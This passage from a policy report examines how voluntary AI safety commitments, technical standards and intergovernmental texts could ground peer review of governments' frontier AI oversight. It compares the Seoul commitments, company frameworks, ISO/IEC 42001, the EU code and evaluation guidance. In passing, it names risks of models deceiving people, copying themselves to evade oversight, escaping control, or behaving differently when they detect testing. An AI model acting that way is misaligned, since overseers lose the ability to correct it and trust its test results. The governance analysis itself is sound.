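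Like the Hiroshima code, the commitments are voluntary and cover what companies do. Ministers at the same summit issued a separate statement about what governments would do. The two texts are easy to confuse, and a peer review could use both.

### Eight commitments by companies

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text sets three outcomes, with eight numbered commitments under them.

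Outcome 1 is that companies manage risks effectively. They will:

- I. assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- II. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and monitor how close a model is to them;
- III. explain which safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds;
- IV. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy it at all;
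- V. keep investing in their ability to do all this.

Outcome 2 is accountability:

- VI. assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the first five commitments.

Outcome 3 is transparency:

- VII. publish how they are carrying out the commitments, and share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments;
- VIII. explain how outsiders, including governments and academics, take part in judging the risks, if they do.

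A threshold might be the point at which a model can help someone with a basic science degree make a known biological weapon. Companies can define thresholds by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or where people use the model. In every case, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would do these things, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

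### Who signed and who published

Sixteen companies signed at first, nine of them American. The others included Zhipu AI from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France and Naver from South Korea. According to MLex (2025), four more joined just before the Paris summit: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

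Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a page kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
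| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

None of the three Chinese signatories has published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed.

A company may publish a framework without fully implementing it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Some of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers.

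### What the ministers promised

The day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. They recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions. They also recognised their increasing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks.

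They also described two such risks. One is a model that gives meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

This is closer to a standard for governments than anything in the Hiroshima code. But recognising a role doesn't commit a government to performing it, so a reviewer would struggle to find a country at fault under that sentence.

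The ministers did set themselves one definite task, which was to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe. They aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release a model, and countries would together set those at which risks become severe.

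The Paris summit ended without agreed thresholds. Nolan reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) that some policymakers saw the summit as the start of a shift from governance to commerce. Experts who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) widely agreed that the computing power used in training shouldn't be the only test of whether a model is too risky. But they were divided over how to set thresholds, and largely divided over what companies should do after a breach.

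Some governments have since required companies to have thresholds but let the companies choose them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The EU's code of practice is similar, but it requires the risk levels to be measurable.

The missing work matters because, under the companies' pledge, their thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If governments agreed on a threshold for help with biological weapons, every signatory should then adjust its framework, without any need to renegotiate the pledge. The common standards promised in the White House accord and Paris Declaration of 2026 could conceivably serve as such an agreement.

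### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI. They scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. A company that only mentioned a practice received 10 percent, and one that said it "may" do something scored lower than one that said it "will".

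Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, and OpenAI scored 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18.

A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent. It would combine, for example, Naver's board oversight, Anthropic's dedicated risk executive and G42's annual outside audits.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practices combined | A common gap |
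|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | No process for finding new kinds of risk |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | No statement of how likely a given harm may be before it is unacceptable |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | Very little on models that escape human control |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | No executive whose job is risk |

The 54 percent figure is probably the most useful number for anyone drafting a standard, because developers can hardly call a practice impossible when a competitor has already promised it. This applies especially to the governance row, since companies can set up board committees and hire auditors without any breakthrough in AI research.

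The low scores need careful interpretation, because Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately demanding benchmark and airlines had decades of accidents to learn from. The researchers also scored only what the frameworks contained, and a company's practice could be better or worse than its framework. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check G42's.

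### Why the scorers had to write the criteria

Signatories must set thresholds, but the commitments don't specify where. Two companies can therefore keep the same promise with very different results.

Suppose a new model can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, and a rival's model already on the market gives similar help. In the framework that METR compared in December 2025, OpenAI measured such help against the tools available in 2021, so the new model would cross its "High" threshold and need strong safeguards before release. Meta's critical threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so Meta could decide that the new model had not reached it because the rival's already gave similar help. Meta has since revised its framework, but both versions of the rule fit the Seoul text.

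The companies also differ on how much harm is too much. xAI used a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither gave the probability at which the risk would become unacceptable, so these figures don't distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster from a one-in-ten chance.

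A reviewer using only the Seoul commitments could confirm that OpenAI, Meta and xAI had all set thresholds, but could not conclude that any threshold was too high. Stelling and colleagues could go further only because they used a standard from outside the commitments. They still mostly scored whether a threshold was clear, not whether it was low enough to prevent a catastrophe.

An earlier set of pledges had the same problem. In 2023 and 2024, companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. They found that the pledges, as written, gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough, so they turned phrases from the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators,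 such as whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. Some of those 11 companies develop few models of their own, and a company can have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private.

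OpenAI scored 83 percent when Wang and colleagues asked whether it could show that it had done what it promised, and 33 percent when Stelling and colleagues asked whether its plans would meet the expectations of an older high-risk industry. Because the studies measured different things, the lower score isn't a sign that OpenAI became less careful.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The FATF's Methodology sets out goals and evidence of this kind for efforts against money laundering.

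### The promise not to build

Companies have found the pledge to stop the hardest of the Seoul commitments to keep in their own policies. METR counted conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, and for halting development in eight. Many of these conditions were weak. For example, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50 percent for its halting policy.

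In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, sets out the company's two main arguments. One is that a developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful competitors, which could leave the world no safer. The other is that a pause rule gives a company a reason not to admit that its model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

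Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it as more honest than leaving in place a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. The old policy already had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. By July, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own.

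Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment depends on how the text is read. The company could point out that signatories may change their approach if they publish their reasons, which it did at length. A critic could answer that this freedom covers only how companies meet the outcomes, and that the promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model has no exception for competition. Both readings are plausible, although the critic's seems closer to the wording, and nobody is responsible for deciding between them.

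Anthropic's argument about competitors also supports involving governments. A company may be unwilling to stop alone but willing to follow a rule that binds its rivals too. Peer review could give each government some evidence that the others were enforcing the rule.

### How the commitments fare on the five tests

The Seoul commitments are more focused than the Hiroshima code because the framework they require deals almost entirely with severe risks. But signatories choose which severe risks to include. G42 began with biological threats and cyberattacks. Cohere rejected nuclear and self-replication risks because it considered the research on them immature, and its framework covered malware and illegal discrimination instead. The ministers' statement would partly fix this by naming deception and the evasion of oversight, which the Hiroshima code leaves out. The statement omits cyberattacks,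 which the code includes, so drafters would do well to combine the two lists.

The Seoul commitments' other advantage is that developers in both the United States and China signed them. These companies agreed that some risks are intolerable, that a company should define them in advance, and that it should stop if it can't control them. No other text for frontier developers considered so far has such agreement from both countries. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed similar domestic commitments in December 2024, including promises to test for severe threats, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A diplomat proposing thresholds as a subject for review could fairly say that companies in both countries already accept the idea.

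Support from their governments is less certain. China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministerial statement. The United States signed under President Biden, but at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 a senior White House official, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI. Peer review leaves oversight with each country, so he wasn't necessarily ruling it out, but his speech was not encouraging.

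The commitments are poorly maintained. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records one update since publication, which added signatories. The text is general enough to age slowly, but the company documents that give it content change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's framework from 2026 alone. Changes can also remove detail. Google DeepMind once set a threshold partly by whether a model could speed up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, and later replaced the figure with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The Seoul commitments have no standing body that could object to such changes.

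The summits that produced the commitments have turned to other subjects. In New Delhi, companies voluntarily committed to publishing anonymised data on how people use their AI and to improving testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Both commitments are worthwhile, and better testing in Hindi or Swahili might reveal safeguards that work only in English. But Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained to Nolan that the official outcome omitted risks such as loss of control, which delegates had discussed urgently in the corridors.

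The Seoul commitments fail the addressee test, though less completely than the Hiroshima code. Several of them mention home governments, as advisers on thresholds, possible evaluators, and recipients of details too sensitive to publish. A reviewer could therefore ask whether a government has commented on its developers' thresholds, tested their models, and received the confidential details. But companies can't be relied on to involve governments, because they need to do so only "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues gave scores of 90 percent to Anthropic and G42 for specifying what they would share and with whom, including the American and Emirati governments, but seven of the twelve companies scored 25 percent or less.

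Governments could make the frameworks binding, as California has begun to do. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as a violation. Making frameworks binding makes a company's promises more credible, but it could also make companies more guarded, as could using the Hiroshima reports as evidence. A standard for governments would therefore need to cover the content of the thresholds. Companies could still propose thresholds, provided an authority could see the evidence, reject a threshold that was too high and block a model that crossed it. Reviewers could then ask how often the authority had rejected a threshold, and why.

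## Technical standards and the EU code of practice

Under the Seoul commitments, developers set thresholds that nobody is responsible for checking. Technical standards are written to be checked, and auditors are already paid to assess companies against them. Four kinds of technical text now cover AI: an international standard on how organisations manage it, European standards that support the AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and shared methods for testing models. An assessor can check more with each of these than with the Hiroshima code, but very little of what can be checked concerns governments.

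### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. This management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how safe its products are. ISO (2023) describes it as a practical way to manage AI risks across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

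An organisation that follows the standard assesses its AI risks, chooses controls to deal with them, checks whether the controls work and corrects those that don't. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The organisation records its chosen controls in a "statement of applicability". A private certification body then audits the system and returns every year. The certificate must be renewed after three years.

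CEPA, a policy research centre, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business among the certificate holders. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that some certificates cover the development of models as well as the products built on them.

Suppose a certified developer trains a model that can guide a biology student through making a dangerous pathogen. An auditor would look for a risk assessment that considers misuse, a record of who decided what, and evidence that the chosen safeguards exist. But the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor doesn't test the model to see whether the remaining risk is tolerable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that the certificate attests to an audited process, not to the safety, lawfulness or fairness of any particular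 system.

ISO's vocabulary adds to the problem. Under ISO's general guidance on risk, an organisation can "treat" a risk by accepting it or by passing it to someone else, such as an insurer. Neither option makes the harm less likely or less severe, so *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses "mitigation" instead.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certification bodies. ISO published it in July 2025 to make audits more consistent, according to ISO (2025). India's national accreditation board reproduces many of its clauses, along with the general rules for certifiers, in a free checklist, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Several of them matter for a peer review:

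- Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for four years or more, and must have spent at least a year on work involving AI.
- If a client withholds confidential records or source code, the certifier must decide whether it can still audit properly, and must refuse to go ahead if it can't.
- The certificate must state that it does not authorise the client to label its products, and the audit is not a check of legal compliance.
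- The certifier must confirm a certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks, but generally can't disclose what the auditors found without the client's consent.

One year of AI-related work is a low requirement for someone examining how a frontier developer handles the risk of biological weapons, although the team as a whole must be competent in the technology it audits. Anthropic (2025) announced its accredited certificate in January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

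The confidentiality rule is the larger obstacle for foreign reviewers. They could confirm that a developer had a certificate and see which activities it covered, but not whether the auditors had found anything wrong. They would learn more by asking the country's regulator whether it had obtained the audit report and what it did after that. A regulator could also earn a certificate itself, since public agencies can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, but this would show only that it managed its own use of AI properly.

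### European standards for high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. A company can show it meets them by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to use these standards, but any that do are given a "presumption of conformity", as *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) explains. In practice, an authority has to assume the company complies unless it has evidence to the contrary. The presumption begins only when the EU lists the standard in its Official Journal.

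ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have this status, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that a certificate doesn't automatically mean compliance with the AI Act. An organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 largely sets its own objectives, whereas the Act imposes them. The European committee is therefore writing a separate quality-management standard, prEN 18286.

Work on the European AI standards is running late. The two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the Commission's request in May 2023, with an original deadline of April 2025. Drafters put prEN 18286 out for public comment only in October 2025, according to the reference list of *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, the most advanced standards were targeted for the fourth quarter of that year and the rest for later. The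 Commission had already proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties themselves, in some cases until December 2027, partly because companies had no finished standards to follow.

Once complete, the standards should be very useful for reviewing oversight of ordinary high-risk products. A reviewer could ask whether a national authority had bought a certified hiring tool, tested it and found the errors the standard was supposed to prevent. The standards would be much less useful for frontier AI. *Lost in Vagueness* examined the work on robustness, meaning how well a system copes with errors, unfamiliar conditions and attacks, and found that it largely left out general-purpose models.

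Several committees write standards that apply to AI agents. One is writing a standard on attacks specific to AI, while others write general cybersecurity standards for digital products under a different EU law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* found no published mapping between the two, so a company that sells an agent must work out for itself how they fit together. A foreign government asked to accept both as the basis for its reviews would have the same difficulty.

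### The safety and security chapter of the EU code

The EU took a faster route for the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act lets developers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Independent experts drafted the code in less than a year, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

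The chapter's ten commitments resemble the Seoul commitments in outline, but developers must also report to a public authority, the EU's AI Office.

| Commitments | What the developer does | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes a safety framework, applies it and keeps it current | Whether the framework matches what staff actually do |
| 2–4 | Identifies and analyses systemic risks, then decides whether they are acceptable | Whether the tests were sound, and whether the decision followed the developer's own criteria |
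| 5–6 | Makes the model safer and protects it from theft | Whether the safeguards and security measures withstand attack |
| 7 | Sends the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release | Whether the report arrived, and whether it justifies the release |
| 8 | Assigns responsibility and resources for managing risk | Whether somebody senior is in charge and has enough staff |
| 9 | Reports serious incidents, within set deadlines | Whether the authority heard about them in time |
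| 10 | Keeps records and publishes summaries where needed | Whether the records are complete |

The code gives developers less freedom to leave out awkward subjects than the Seoul commitments did. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Cohere left nuclear risk out of its framework, which would be hard to defend if one of its models were large enough for the code to cover.

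The code is also stricter about evidence. Its third appendix requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have both internal validity, meaning that they measure what they are meant to measure, and external validity, meaning that their results hold outside the laboratory. Developers must also use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

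Developers still propose their own limits on acceptable risk, so the code doesn't fully prevent lenient ones. But the limits must be measurable, and the AI Office can question them. From August 2026, the Act also allows the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the whole code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer appeared on the first list. Refusing to sign does not exempt a company from the Act, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies.

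### Could an EU text be used to judge other countries?

The code may affect how developers behave outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. Iradukunda expects signatories to follow the code everywhere in effect, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market would cost too much. Christoph thinks a company can sell the same model worldwide and give only its European customers the extra documents, but makes a partial exception for frontier models, where the rules might eventually require changes to the model. Iradukunda's view is therefore at least plausible for the severe risks that a peer review would cover.

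Even if that claim is right, it is about companies. If OpenAI followed the code in every country where it operates, American users might be safer, but the report on each new model would go to Brussels. A reviewer of the United States would still need to know whether any American authority had seen the same information and could act on it.

Other governments also have good reasons to reject the code as a standard for reviews. They did not negotiate it, and European regulators would have an obvious advantage in a review based on their own rules. The White House has rejected centralised oversight, so it is unlikely to accept grades based on an EU document, and China is unlikely to be more willing.

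Other governments could adopt the code's content more easily than its authority. For example, governments could agree that a public body should receive a developer's evidence on severe risks before a frontier model is released, and should be able to demand more tests. To show that it meets this criterion, the EU could cite the code's seventh commitment and the AI Office's powers, while another country could cite a licence, or a contract that gives its safety institute access to unreleased models. The code would then be one accepted way to meet the criterion, and the EU, like other governments, would have to prove that its method works.

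### Shared methods for testing models

Whatever rules a government adopts, its officials need to know whether a model's test results are reliable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on this problem. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it narrowed its focus to measurement.

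In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement on automated evaluations, in which software scores a model's answers. They appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, state how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages and cultures. They left five questions open, including what information evaluators should keep secret and how to test a whole AI system rather than a model.

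The network followed this in July with fuller guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Much of it is specific enough to check. For example, it covers how evaluators adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model. If they try twenty prompts on the same questions and report the best score, some of that score is luck. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: a handful for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 percent for adjusting the prompts and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final result.

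An evaluator with a 200-question test might use 4 questions for experiments, 150 for adjustments and 46 for the final score. If the model answers 23 of the 46 correctly, it scores 50 percent, but with so few questions the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points. A government that had set a danger threshold at 60 percent couldn't tell from this result whether the model was below it. A reviewer could ask to see how the evaluator divided the questions, the margin of error and the decision that officials based on the score.

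The guidance also covers problems that an average score can hide. For example, a model might find the answers online or behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. Evaluators should keep full logs and read samples of them, especially from failed or odd runs.

The guidance's main weakness as a standard is its narrow scope. It covers automated tests, which the network chose partly because new evaluators are likely to start with them. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, studies of whether a model helps people carry out a dangerous task, and how to interpret results. These areas matter most for judging severe risk. A country could follow the guidance perfectly without finding out whether a model helps novices make a pathogen.

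The United States also qualified its support. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American government described the consensus as "preliminary" and gave countering authoritarian influence as one aim of its participation. This is an awkward basis for a standard China is supposed to accept. There may still be technical common ground, because the World Internet Conference has also called for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence.

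### Accreditors that review one another

Certification to technical standards has its own form of peer review. A hospital in Japan might buy software from a Canadian company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but know nothing about the Canadian certifier, which may be careless or too eager to please the company that pays it. A national accreditation body therefore checks the certifier. Foreign accreditation bodies then check the national body against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, which covers matters such as competence and impartiality. If the foreign evaluators are satisfied, accreditation bodies abroad recognise the national body's work.

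According to *Peer Evaluators* by IAAC, the accreditation group for the Americas, evaluators read an accreditor's documents, watch its staff assess a certifier or laboratory, and examine how it reaches decisions. In the Asia-Pacific region, evaluators sort their findings by seriousness. APAC (2026) defines a "comment" as a finding that a practice meets the requirement but could be better, which is close to a suggestion from an IAEA team. A separate panel reviews the evaluators' report.

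EA (2026) reports that 44 of the European group's 47 members have joined its recognition agreement. The group scheduled 21 peer evaluations for 2026 and had completed 12 by the end of June, including one of Montenegro's accreditor that fell outside the ordinary cycle. The group must also undergo an evaluation by the global organisation, planned for the second half of the year.

Countries can join mutual recognition one subject at a time. Iceland's accreditor is recognized only for inspection, while Austria's is recognized for almost everything from calibration to reference materials. To add biobanking (storing biological samples for research), the European group trained evaluators, found at least nine accreditors willing to be examined, and decided to start mutual recognition once two had passed. Governments could introduce AI peer review in the same way, perhaps starting with incident reporting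 in countries without an office able to evaluate models.

Two organisations used to run the global system, one for laboratories and one for certification and related work. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced them on 1 January 2026. It brings together accreditors and other interested bodies from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*. Regional groups still support the peer evaluations.

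European accreditors demanded changes to the merged organisation's documents and raised the possibility of leaving, according to DAkkS's *41 WTO countries demand significant changes to GLOBAC documents*. DAkkS, Germany's accreditor, attended the April 2026 meetings only as an observer, and the economics ministry will decide whether it joins (DAkkS, 2026). EA's *Highlights of the 60th General Assembly* (2026) reports that a revised constitution gives national law precedence over the organisation's requirements. Even in this technical field, governments wanted assurance that an international body couldn't overrule their laws.

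Regulators use the accreditation system, but nobody in it reviews them. In a letter to regulators (NATA, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation*, 2026), Global ACI suggests a clause for laws and contracts that would require certificates to come from properly accredited bodies. A government decides whether to use the clause, which products need a certificate and what happens to a company without one. Peer evaluators examine none of those choices, so a country could have an excellent accreditor but no law on frontier AI.

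The system could still support a peer review of AI oversight. A law that relies on outside audits, like the one in Illinois, depends on the quality of the auditors. India's accreditor already has its checklist for AI certifiers, and the American one runs a similar programme, described in ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*. Reviewers could ask whether a competent body checks the auditors a government relies on. But if the auditors work to ISO/IEC 42001, even a flawless chain of accreditation would show only that they had checked the developer's processes competently.

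### Precision, speed and who does the drafting

All four texts fail the addressee test, though the EU code comes closest to passing because a public authority receives the developer's evidence. The texts differ more on the other tests.

| Text | Assessability | Severe risks | Acceptance | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | High, for processes | Only if the organisation identifies them | Broad, including the American and Chinese standards bodies | Slow |
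| European harmonised standards | Probably high once finished | Little on frontier models | Mainly the EU market | Already late |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Fairly high, though developers propose the limits | Four required risks | Most leading American developers, but not Meta | Possible without amending the Act |
| International Network's practices | High, for one type of test | Leaves out many of the most relevant tests | Ten members, without China | Fast so far |

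ISO's main advantage is its membership. National standards bodies vote on its texts, and those of the United States and China both take part in its AI committee. No other text here has that kind of support from both countries. But ISO is slower than the network. It took 19 months after publishing ISO/IEC 42001 to publish the companion standard for certifiers, while the network went from a meeting in December 2025 to detailed guidance in July 2026. A small group can agree faster, especially when it leaves out the hardest subjects.

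Another problem is that ISO charges for its standards: 225 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001 and 159 for ISO/IEC 42006. A government can easily afford this, but peer review depends on journalists, opposition politicians and campaigners being able to read the standard and see where their country fell short. The FATF and the IAEA publish their texts for free. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had been wrong to withhold harmonised standards on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. Governments would do well to buy the right to publish a technical standard before adopting it for AI reviews.

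Companies' influence over the drafting is harder to deal with. The experts on standards committees are mostly volunteers, and large companies can best afford to let staff spend years on a text. Their employees often know the technology better than anyone in government, and a standard written without them might demand tests that don't work. But they also have an incentive to favor requirements their employers already meet. The EU gave the final say on its code to independent experts, although model developers had separate workshops with them. This seems a better balance for rules on severe risk, where the regulated companies would gain most from a lenient threshold.

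Standards bodies could conceivably write requirements for AI regulators, as they did for accreditors in ISO/IEC 17011. Some of the content would carry over easily, including the requirements on competence, impartiality and handling complaints. But accreditors submit to foreign evaluators because their countries' exporters need certificates that buyers abroad will accept. AI regulators have no comparable reason to submit unless governments create one, for instance by accepting safety tests only from countries that have passed a review.

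## Texts already addressed to governments

The OECD's AI Principles, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics already set out what governments should do, unlike the company codes and technical standards. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) count all three among existing international efforts and say that many of these efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

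### The OECD's recommendations and its review of Germany

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The first half sets out five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI. The second half makes five recommendations to governments:

- invest in AI research and development;
- foster an inclusive ecosystem for AI, including access to data and computing power;
- shape a policy environment that helps trustworthy AI and works across borders;
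- build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market;
- cooperate internationally on trustworthy AI.

The strongest safety language in the OECD text is in the first half. One principle is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe, and since 2024 it has included the ability to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. This comes fairly close to addressing loss of control. The recommendations to governments are mostly about helping AI develop, but governments also agree to promote and implement the principles. A reviewer could therefore ask how a country makes sure its developers can shut a model down, though the OECD text has no criteria for judging the answer.

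The OECD's 2024 review of Germany's AI policy followed the headings of Germany's own AI strategy: skilled people, research, use by business, the world of work, regulation and society. It also covered computing infrastructure and looked more closely at the environment, health care and the public sector. The OECD compared Germany with other countries and interviewed people who work on AI in Germany.

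The review of Germany had no heading for oversight of frontier models. This is partly reasonable, because Germany hosts none of the leading frontier developers and the EU's AI Office supervises the largest models. But a country that does host a leading developer could do well in such a review without anybody asking whether its officials had ever seen the results of a dangerous-capability test.

The OECD also runs an online inventory of national AI policies, with profiles of 89 states. Schwab and colleagues point out that inventories like this often record which instruments a country has, but not what duties those instruments impose, on whom, or with what legal force. A reviewer would have to find these details separately.

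### What the Council of Europe treaty requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Unlike the OECD Principles, the convention will legally bind the governments that ratify it, once it enters into force.

Two duties in the treaty, Council of Europe (2024), would be especially useful to a reviewer. Under Article 16, each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must require testing "where appropriate", before a system's first use and after significant changes. Under Article 26, each party must have an oversight body that works independently and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. This requirement is close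 to the IAEA's requirement for nuclear regulators, and the company codes contain no similar requirement.

Each party must report on its activities within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, in which every party has a seat. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, though its recommendations won't be binding.

The treaty doesn't provide for country visits, grades or examination by other governments. But it lets the Conference decide the format and process of the reports, and the Conference must adopt its rules by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The parties could probably use those rules to have foreign experts examine each report without amending the treaty, though any one party could block this.

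### Companies, national security and research

The full set of duties applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a government must "address" the risks, but it can either apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, as the European Commission (2025) proposed.

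The second option is very flexible. The Council of Europe (2024) accepts in its explanatory report on the treaty that a government may not need new legislation and can use voluntary measures. A country with several frontier developers could therefore point to the Seoul commitments and argue that it had met its obligation. A reviewer might find this unconvincing but would have trouble showing that the country had broken the treaty.

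Governments also don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and the treaty doesn't cover national defence at all. The explanatory report limits the national security exclusion somewhat, because a system with both civilian and security uses is still covered in its civilian uses. But testing whether AI can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks is often security work, so a government could decline to discuss these tests, even though a review of frontier AI would most need to examine them.

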